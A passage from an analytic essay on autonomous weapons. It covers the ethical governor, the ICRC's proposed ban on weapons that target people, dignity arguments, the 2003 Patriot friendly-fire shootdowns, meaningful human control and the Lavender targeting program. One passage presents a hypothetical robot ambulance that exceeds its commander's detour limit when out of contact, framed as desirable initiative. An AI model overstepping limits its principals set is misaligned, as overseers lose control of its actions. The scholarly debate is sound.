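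Sharkey borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for names that describe what programmers hope their code does. McDermott suggested replacing such a name with a meaningless one, such as "G0034", and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. One of the prototype's rules includes a condition called "TargetDiscriminated", which records only that a classification passed a threshold. If that condition were called "G0034", few people would take it as assurance that the weapon would spare civilians.

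Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to respect distinction: adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and common sense about their surroundings. He wrote that cameras and similar devices might show that something was human but little else. That claim is out of date, because ordinary AI systems can now describe what the people in a photograph are wearing and carrying. His point about definition holds up better. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep may depend on facts that no camera can record.

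Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, answers that critics like Sharkey misread the law. On his reading, distinction mainly governs how armies use weapons. It prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful where there are no civilians. Sharkey describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives onto enemy radars and cannot tell whether a radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or on a school. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood discusses a similar case, missiles that seek the strongest radio source and may therefore hit a civilian one. He calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who fired the missile in the wrong place.

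Wood's argument succeeds against the claim that such weapons are unlawful everywhere. It is less reassuring to anyone who doubts that armies will use them only in the right places, and Sharkey's call for a ban concerns robots that range freely. Much therefore depends on whether a commander under pressure would respect the weapon's limits and whether the supplier had explained them. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* itself observes that an engineer may easily predict what a complex machine will do when a layperson can only guess. If so, a weapon can become less reliable simply because its designers didn't explain how it behaves.

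Surrender is harder to deal with by choosing where the weapon is used. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* suggests that an army could arguably send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench within a short period, since gunners who shell a trench make no further judgments while firing. But the law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as surrendering or incapacitated, and Wood accepts that combat systems must be able to recognise and respond to a surrender. A drone's camera may clearly film raised hands that a gunner several miles away cannot see. Better sensors could therefore bring heavier duties, and a drone attack on soldiers filmed surrendering would be harder to excuse than shelling by a gunner who could not see them.

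Proportionality raises a similar problem. Sharkey separates the easy version, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, from the hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The governor's search handles the easy version, though imperfectly, as the example showed. People answered the hard one months earlier, for all convoys, when they set the governor's table of acceptable harm.

### Judgment, rules and reasons

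In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no list of rules can fully capture morality, because following any list will eventually be wrong in some case, and recognising such a case takes judgment. On their view, a machine that only follows rules would sometimes do wrong even with better sensors and no malfunction.

Arkin argues that the laws of war already spell out much of what the software needs. The logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases," he told an interviewer for Robohub. Some rules are that explicit, but even the rule that protects hospitals has exceptions, since a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. The rule of proportionality requires judgment about what counts as "excessive." Arkin's design sensibly withholds fire in such cases, but this may leave soldiers undefended, and an army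 that found the governor too cautious could make its table more permissive.

Another reply is to stop writing rules and train a system on examples of good decisions, which might capture distinctions that nobody can put into words. Arkin and colleagues kept this kind of machine learning out of the governor because they wanted operators to be able to read every constraint before accepting responsibility for it. An army that answered the objection from rules this way would lose some of the transparency that made Arkin's proposal attractive, and it would still need evidence that the training had worked.

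Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who obeys every rule. Most of us would object to sending him, which suggests that we want soldiers to act for the right reasons as well as do the right things, and a machine cannot act for reasons of this kind.

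We may be uneasy about the racist partly because we doubt that he would keep to the rules once nobody was watching, but a machine has no hatred to hide. Even if he did obey, he would still hold his victims in contempt, which a machine does not. A machine lacks good reasons in the way an artillery shell does, and few people think shells are wrong for that reason. Sharkey, who opposes these weapons, makes a similar point with a thermostat that stops the owner of a care home from freezing the residents. The thermostat is not ethical, because whoever had it installed made the moral decision.

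The argument has more force if it is about the people behind the machine. Those who wrote the governor's table had reasons for accepting two deaths per convoy, but they had no reasons concerning the family in the taxi, whom they had never heard of. A gunner firing at a map reference often has none either. So the objection counts against a good deal of modern warfare, and its special application to autonomous weapons depends on how much one thinks a person would have noticed. (Sparrow's objection from respect also survives perfect accuracy.)

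### What would count as doing at least as well

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not establish how accurately weapons recognise targets in realistic conditions. Wood points to the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That use shows that armies find the systems worth having, but it is little evidence of how often they strike the wrong vehicle. Both armies, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults, which Wood says can make vehicles harder for both humans and machines to identify.

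A useful trial would test soldiers and machines on the same scenes, count missed targets as well as wrongful attacks, and include opponents who try to fool the sensors. Sharkey noted that British teenagers evade surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets, and an army could presumably use more effective methods.

The trial would also have to be large. At the invented rates of 20 wrongful attacks in 1,000 for the machines and 30 for the soldiers, testers would need about 3,800 trial attacks by each side to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. They would need another 7,600 or so in total for each additional setting in which the rates might differ, and would have to repeat some of the attacks whenever an update changed the classifier. A manufacturer that reports no errors in 100 trial attacks has shown only that the true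 rate is probably below 3 per cent, the soldiers' rate in this example.

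## The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people

Even a trial that large would show only whether machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) separated that question, "can they do it?", from "should they do it?" He argued that a fully autonomous weapon should not attack people even if it chose targets better than humans do and saved many lives. The ICRC wants states to write a version of this view into law.

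In May 2021, after six years of calling for limits of some kind, the ICRC (2021) asked states for binding rules with three parts:

1. Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. Ban autonomous weapons that are meant for use against people, or that anyone uses in that way.
3. Restrict the rest by limiting their targets, area, duration and number of strikes, by keeping them away from civilians, and by requiring a supervisor who can step in and switch them off.

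The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that the position drew on campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and on the US government, which wanted armies to comply with existing law. He expected the argument to turn to what "unpredictable" means. Nobody can fully explain why the image classifier in the radar-hunting munitions accepts one lorry and rejects another, so a strict reading of the first ban would cover most weapons with machine-learned profiles. The ICRC's clearest example is the narrower case of a weapon that keeps learning after launch and so changes what it attacks.

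The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), submitted in August, proposed exact wording for the ban. One clause would ban, in all circumstances, weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. A second clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, a limit the ICRC had mentioned in 2021 only as an example. Earlier drafts in the Geneva talks had included this second limit, but the 2026 draft contained neither clause. The ICRC still urged states to start negotiating from the 2026 draft.

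### A ship's gun, a tank-hunting munition and a drone that hunts infantry

A warship's missile-defence gun would remain lawful. Its radar looks for small, fast objects heading for the ship, and a missile is military by nature and has nobody inside. The ICRC's other limits would still apply, but they largely match how armed forces already use such guns.

The ICRC would also permit an anti-tank munition that scans the ground for the heat and outline of an armoured vehicle and fires at the first match, as long as no civilians are nearby. It would permit this even though a strike will probably kill the three or four people in the tank. The second clause would forbid adding ordinary lorries to the target profile, even if the enemy moves troops in them, because ordinary lorries are not military by nature.

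The proposal would make it illegal to develop a drone that finds and attacks infantry on its own, or to use one anywhere, even over a trench with no civilians for miles. It would also ban sentry guns that fire at people without human approval and quadcopters that use facial recognition to find and attack a particular person. A pilot could still fly the same kind of drone into a soldier by remote control.

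Designers might try to get around the ban by training the drone to look for rifles instead of people. The ICRC counts enemy weapons as military by nature, so the second clause might permit this drone, even though it would in effect target whoever held the rifle. The words "otherwise represents" in the first clause would probably cover it, but only if an inspector examined what the classifier had learned rather than relying on the manufacturer's description.

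### Why the ICRC treats people differently from tanks

The ICRC's legal argument is that a person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, in ways that a target profile is unlikely to capture. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so, but the two thefts would look the same on camera. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise the wounded could strike them repeatedly and leave no survivors, which might violate the ban on fighting without quarter.

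Tanks change status less often than people and are harder to mistake for anything civilian, but the difference is one of degree. A tank's crew can also be wounded or want to surrender, and a munition that recognizes tanks by their hulls will detect neither.

These are all arguments about mistakes, so better target recognition would weaken them. The ICRC also argues that weapons that target people would spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups, and that police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary. Better recognition would not remove this concern, which applies less to anti-tank weapons because they are of little use against a demonstration.

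The ICRC also cites the precedents of landmines and blinding lasers. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996. In 1997 most of them gave up on restrictions and banned mines that people set off, while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. They banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people apart from mines, and it hoped states would again impose a ban before such weapons were used. These precedents show that a ban can distinguish between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects, but not that this is the right distinction for autonomous weapons.

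### The dignity argument

The ethical case for the ban usually rests on human dignity. Killing someone is a decision about that person, so somebody should consider whether to do it and be free to decide against it. When a weapon strikes because sensor data matched a profile, its designers have considered a pattern and the commander has considered an area, but no one has considered whether to kill the particular person who dies. On this view, the strike wrongs that person even if he is an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed and nobody else is hurt.

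Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), say that such a weapon reduces its victim to a data point. They object to the usual emphasis on civilians because it implies that killing soldiers this way would be acceptable. They quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who calls deaths without a deliberate human decision "meaningless and arbitrary". Others start from Kant's principle that we must never treat people as mere objects. Ariadna Pop's post for the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), cites Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who think that programming a machine to kill a human abandons the concept of dignity altogether. Stop Killer Robots' *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns* quotes Heyns's further objection that machines "lack morality and mortality". The ICRC stresses that a person may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful.

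Rosert and Sauer openly acknowledge the tactical appeal of the dignity argument. Technology might one day refute the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but better sensors could not refute the argument from dignity. Rosert and Sauer also expect it to win over the public, whose dislike of these weapons is "mostly visceral". Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist whom they count among the sceptics, agrees that the argument could have campaigning advantages. These advantages do not show that it is sound. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, warns that disgust is an unreliable guide in ethics, since people recoil from harmless things and accept seriously wrong ones.

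### Artillery shells and bombs from 15,000 feet

Leveringhaus separates the decision to kill from the smaller choice of which person to kill. In his example, a human, Tam, makes the first decision by programming a weapon to attack enemy combatants. The weapon then selects which combatant to strike. Leveringhaus compares this selection to the fall of a mortar shell, which an operator fires toward enemy positions and which kills whoever happens to be where it lands. If the shell does not violate that person's dignity, it is hard to see why the autonomous weapon would.

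Saying that a human attacker at least understands what a life is worth does not help the dignity argument either. NATO's pilots over Kosovo in 1999 bombed given coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them does. In 2016 the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher similarly doubted that it matters much to the victims whether the aircraft threatening them has a pilot.

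Mines are a worse comparison for the critics. Laying them shows no respect for whoever steps on them, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so a defender of the dignity argument can agree that mines are objectionable for the same reason.

One could reply that artillery is different because the gunner cannot see the man, whereas a drone's camera films him and somebody could look at the footage. Having the footage and not looking at it seems more contemptuous than firing blind. But this reply implies that a weapon becomes more disrespectful as its sensors improve. It also would not apply when jamming cuts the video link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. The reply supports a duty to look when possible, which is much weaker than a ban.

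Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that the people who program the weapon and the leaders who authorise it could do the moral reflection earlier. Like the people who filled in the governor's table, they would be judging a category and not the particular soldier. This satisfies the dignity argument only if judging a category is enough, as nearly everyone accepts it is for artillery.

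Leveringhaus makes a more modest argument. Soldiers have often declined, out of pity or mercy, to shoot enemies they were entitled to kill. Even a bomber pilot has to press the button and could refuse, but an autonomous weapon will carry out its program. He argues that something is lost when nobody can change their mind, even though the enemy soldier had no right to be spared. Because no right is involved, he accepts that saving enough lives could justify the loss. His argument puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons, but he does not think it shows that using them is always wrong.

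### Is dignity too vague?

Leveringhaus points out that people on both sides of the assisted suicide debate appeal to dignity, and Birnbacher warned against stretching the concept to cover every serious wrong. Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, yet the laws of war depend on them.

That reply only partly succeeds. Lawyers argue about how many civilian deaths make an attack on a bridge disproportionate, but they agree that destroying a village to kill one sentry would be. With dignity and autonomous weapons, even the central case is disputed. Specifying the kind of dignity helps. The lawyer Ozlem Ulgen, in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes dignity as a status that carries rights and duties from dignity as respectful treatment. If respectful treatment requires somebody to consider the individual before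 killing him, the argument is no longer vague. But it then implies that most artillery fire is wrong too, so making it precise does not answer Leveringhaus's objection.

### Would the victims rather have the accurate weapon?

If autonomous weapons made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers, a farmer living near the front would surely choose the machines. It would be strange to tell him that we had chosen the soldiers out of respect for his dignity, even though they put his life at greater risk.

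Rosert and Sauer reject the claim that "when you are dead, you are dead", arguing that it matters to the dying person whether a human made the decision. They think it matters even more to the society doing the killing, which may lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its members carries the burden of killing. The argument about society is stronger, because the farmer's preference does not refute it. But on that argument the ban protects the attacking society's interests, and the farmer could fairly ask why he should run a greater risk to preserve the attacker's conscience.

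The preference argument also has a gap. It works for civilians and soldiers trying to surrender, because an accurate weapon would spare them more often. But an accurate drone is more likely to kill an enemy infantryman who is still fighting, so he might well prefer a human opponent who could miss or hesitate. Most of the people an infantry-hunting drone is built to kill are in his position, so one cannot defend the drone by saying its victims would choose it.

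In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that the principle of distinction itself rests on respect for the enemy's humanity, and that autonomous weapons fail to show that respect. He concedes that the strongest version of this argument requires us to think of the robot as the one doing the killing. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use, whether it insults the enemy depends on custom. He still thinks this is enough to demand a prohibition, though his conclusion is more qualified than campaigners' use of it suggests.

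Custom governs much of what armies owe their enemies. Societies differ on what counts as mistreating a corpse, but a soldier who knowingly mistreats an enemy's body still wrongs someone. If respect works this way, a treaty would help create the standard it enforces. Years of routine use would work against that standard, as officers and the public came to see a profile match as an ordinary way to die. Shaping what people accept as normal is Lukes's third form of power, and it gives the ICRC a reason to hurry that does not depend on error rates.

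### Systematic killing

Arkin considered machines' lack of anger an advantage. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), answer that some of the worst killing in history was systematic, carried out by people following procedures. They argue that autonomous weapons reproduce this danger because sorting people into categories to be destroyed encourages an army to value them less, and because those who run the process gradually stop acting as moral agents who might question it.

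The comparison with artillery is weaker here, because Renic and Schwarz are concerned with what happens to an institution over thousands of strikes. A fleet of drones might be able to search a district for everyone who fits a description, which a battery of guns cannot do. If the designers made that description too broad, every drone would repeat the error, with no tired or doubtful soldier to interrupt it.

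However, the argument is partly a prediction about how people will behave, and history supports it only by analogy. In the worst historical cases, the organisers wanted to kill defenceless people. An army that uses drones against armed soldiers in a lawful war has a different aim, and it might not go on to target the defenceless. Researchers could look for evidence in whether crews who supervise such weapons widen their target profiles or report fewer doubts over time. The danger can also arise when a person takes the last step, since officers who approved long lists of names without reading them would be open to the same criticism.

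### Which ban does the argument support?

Rosert and Sauer want a comprehensive ban and worry that emphasizing civilians will lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas. But their own argument doesn't support a comprehensive ban, because a ship's gun that shoots down a missile doesn't kill anyone whom a human should have judged first. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC also says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, and Heyns accepted autonomous targeting under meaningful human control.

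The dignity argument does not fit the ICRC's narrower ban either. The tank's crew die because a hull matched a profile, and nobody considered them, just as nobody considered the infantryman. If the argument is sound, the ban should also cover objects with people inside and exempt only empty ones. The ICRC partly acknowledged this in a 2021 note, writing that the ethical concerns could also apply to crewed aircraft, vehicles and buildings, but were "most acute" when the weapon targets people directly.

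A better reason to draw the line at people is that a soldier cannot stop looking like a person, whereas a tank crew can stop matching the target profile by climbing out and running. Crews will rarely have enough warning to do this, but those who know that such munitions are in use nearby can abandon their vehicles in advance. A soldier can save himself by surrendering only if the designers built the software to recognise surrender and it recognises his way of doing it.

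The dignity argument alone therefore does not establish either ban. But a ban on weapons aimed at people is still well supported, mainly because such weapons are hard to surrender to and likely to spread. Sparrow's point about custom and the worry about systematic killing are additional reasons. Part of this support is provisional, because an army that could prove that its drones reliably accept surrender would have met much of the ICRC's legal objection. It would still have to explain how it would keep the same drones from police forces and militias that might switch that feature off.

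## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: what counts as human control

The ICRC's proposal would leave missile-defence weapons such as the American Patriot lawful. The Patriot's radar and computer track and classify what is in the air, and operators at screens can fire or hold fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three aircrew.

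The crew that hit the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so the attack was not autonomous in the strict sense. It is still a good test of the condition that humans keep real control over what a weapon attacks, because humans made the final decision but it is doubtful that they controlled the result.

### One minute to decide

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it.

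The battery's computer stored a description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so would threaten the battery. The Tornado's descent matched that description. The battery also sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. It received no reply, which was also one of the criteria for a hostile missile. The crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

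According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board reached the same conclusion.

### Criteria, transponders, training and command

The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board's list of contributory factors shows that different people made mistakes, mostly before the Tornado took off.

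The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A broad target profile makes sense for an army that does not know where it will fight next, but by March 2003 the army did know, and somebody could have narrowed the profile.

The identification equipment failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. There is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission, although ground crew had found its encrypted mode working before the engines started. The board concluded that a reply in that mode would have prevented the attack. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A transponder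 without power might not have answered in that mode either, but the board thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

The army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi ones or to false alarms. The army had thus taught something close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, and had given the crew few reasons for doubt, although this bias usually counts as a weakness in the operator. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, since a real anti-radiation missile could kill a crew that waited even a minute.

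The remaining faults lay with command. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this operating "autonomously", meaning alone. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. Whoever wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriots were. Pilots had instructions for flying home with a failed transponder, but the board found them misleading, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had failed.

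### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White as he returned to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe what the crew saw or how long they had. In another incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

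The Defense Science Board criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between air-defence systems, and the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol. That protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of chances for a Patriot to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

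Patriots destroyed a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft were their only targets, nearly one target in five was friendly. The example of the radar lorries on the busy road shows the same effect. The Patriots did stop at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all of them, so the remedy could not simply be to slow down every crew.

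The Defense Science Board added that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had revealed it. The Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix the problem.

### The airliner that was climbing

The Patriot shootdowns alone do not show that crews should trust their computers less, because fifteen years earlier a crew had killed far more people by acting against what its computer displayed. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that the airliner was climbing and that the ship's Aegis air-defence system showed this. But the crew told the captain that it was descending, and a senior officer who could have checked did not.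 The captain fired about four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on the radar. Another American warship nearby had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat plane.

The *Vincennes* crew acted against correct data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed a wrong classification. The designers of Aegis still had some part in the *Vincennes* mistake. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. The Navy later redesigned the displays. Telling crews to trust a system more, or less, would not have solved both cases, because they needed to know when it was likely to mislead them.

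### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 to demand more than a person who presses a button when a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what such control requires. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. A person under a powerful drug may fail the first condition, and a brainwashed person may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply versions of both conditions to a whole system of people and machines.

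Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so it would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error, but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The reasons the system tracks may be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. They may also be bad, since a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have full control over it.

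The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold him or her to account for it. Philosophers usually illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who has lost control by the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The same person must understand both things. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition and there is a responsibility gap.

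The Patriot was supposed to destroy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but its computer responded to a certain kind of descent without an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. The Tornado fit that pattern, so the computer mistook it for a missile. The crew were also part of the system and could have corrected the computer, but they had little other information. The system as a whole therefore failed to track the difference between missiles and friendly aircraft.

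The Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on only two of 41,000 sorties, a record its defenders could cite as evidence of reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfect and that somebody must set a threshold for reliability. Whether the Patriot was reliable enough therefore depends on which flights one counts. It did very well over all friendly flights, but may have done very badly with friendly aircraft that were descending towards a battery and not answering its challenge. The narrower group seems the right one to judge by, because exercises had shown that the IFF system often failed and every aircraft has to descend to land.

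Tracing is harder to apply. The crew presumably knew they would have to answer for a launch, but their training had not prepared them for false alarms. Whoever chose the criteria must have known how broad they were, but may not have known that a battery would be near a return route without its communications equipment. The people who planned the routes knew where aircraft would fly but did not allow for the missiles. If tracing requires somebody who actually understood how these facts combined, no such person appears in either the British or the American summary.

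But the condition requires only that somebody be "in the position to understand", and senior officers could have put these facts together. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence. On this reading, the Patriot met the tracing condition even though it killed the Tornado's crew. The crew's relatives at least have someone who is answerable, in Himmelreich's sense, even if nobody is to blame. Those in charge had more to explain after White's death, since a Patriot had destroyed an allied aircraft less than two weeks before.

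### How weak control became normal

Bode and Watts regard the Patriot as typical. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had destroyed airliners or friendly aircraft. As designers automated more of the work, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. In automatic mode, several short-range systems can reportedly detect and attack a target in about six seconds. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020, killing 176 people, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach its superiors.

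Bode and Watts's central claim is that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm that a few seconds of supervision is an acceptable role for a human. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts fear that this habit will undercut diplomats' attempts to agree on a stricter standard. If they are right, this is an example of Lukes's third form of power. But armies may tolerate weak control in missile defence because nothing slower would stop a missile, without thinking it acceptable elsewhere. The Defense Science Board also objected openly and asked for more operator control over the Patriot. Bode and Watts answer that expert criticism has led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep automating. All four of the systems they studied closely had already failed, however, so we cannot tell from these cases how often crews catch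 a computer's mistake.

They derive three conditions for control at the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, through little fault of their own.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control is the wrong requirement. They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene. Such oversight may require a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to human speed, removing much of the reason to use it. They would rather extend "mission command" to machines. Under this doctrine, which many Western armies profess, a commander sets the purpose, the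 limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. They argue that this creates no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the machine's deployment.

Hepworth and colleagues work through the example of a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, and the vehicle takes it even though its message fails to get through. The commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative one would want from a human subordinate.

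That seems right for an ambulance, whose patient might die if it stopped to wait for permission. A weapon that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would be far more dangerous, because a commander who learns of a wrongful strike halfway through can seldom undo it.

The Patriot battery already worked in a similar way, although the subordinates were human. Its purpose was to protect ground troops from missiles, and it had permission to defend itself while largely cut off from headquarters. Hepworth and colleagues could fairly object that good command also requires certified machines, thorough training and constant two-way communication, but Bode and Watts make similar demands. The two standards differ most when communication fails. Under the standard of meaningful control, a crew that cannot see the wider situation lacks that control and should normally hold fire, whereas under mission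 command it may act on its last instructions.

### Would either standard have saved the aircrew?

A strict control standard would probably have saved the Tornado's crew if the army had applied it before sending the battery into the field. Commanders would have had to wait for the communications equipment or suspend the battery's permission to fire in self-defence. A crew that had practised with false alarms might also have used the minute it had to watch the flight path change. But the standard would have put the battery in greater danger from a real anti-radiation missile, although the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention Iraq firing any.

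The command standard could have achieved the same result through better limits, such as criteria confined to Iraqi missiles. But the criteria that failed were also limits people had set in advance, and the standard includes no independent way to discover that such limits are too broad. It would depend on testing and on designers telling commanders which aircraft might match the criteria.

Some remedies depended on neither standard and would reduce the number of hard cases a weapon has to classify. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a radio check after take-off, either of which might have revealed the Tornado's fault. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that self-driving cars could have their own lanes, so they would also count the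 corridors as a way to improve tracking.

The F/A-18 is a harder case, partly because so much about it is secret. It also shows a problem with an obvious compromise, which is to let the Patriot respond automatically to ballistic missiles but require human deliberation before it fires at anything else. The Patriot had classified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile, so under this compromise it would have fired automatically. The reason for automating the response to ballistic missiles is that, according to John Hawley, a Patriot expert whom Bode and Watts quote, these attacks are too complex and too fast for direct human participation.

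## Lavender in Gaza: approving targets that software selects

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, because it believed a missile was coming towards it. Israeli intelligence officers who approved bombing targets in Gaza in late 2023 faced no such deadline, yet one of them has said he spent 20 seconds on each person. Lavender, the program that proposed those people, and the Gospel, which proposes buildings, are decision-support systems. They are not autonomous weapons, because an officer approved the targets and the air force then bombed them. But if the officer's approval changes nothing, the software has in effect selected the target.

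### What the intelligence officers described

Yuval Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published it that April.

According to these officers, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, a method it had previously reserved for senior commanders. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were, so Lavender was meant to identify them. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics they shared, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 described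 a similar program in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious characteristics included changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

Four of the officers said Lavender had marked roughly 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent his 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, usually by voice, because the armed groups have no women. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval.

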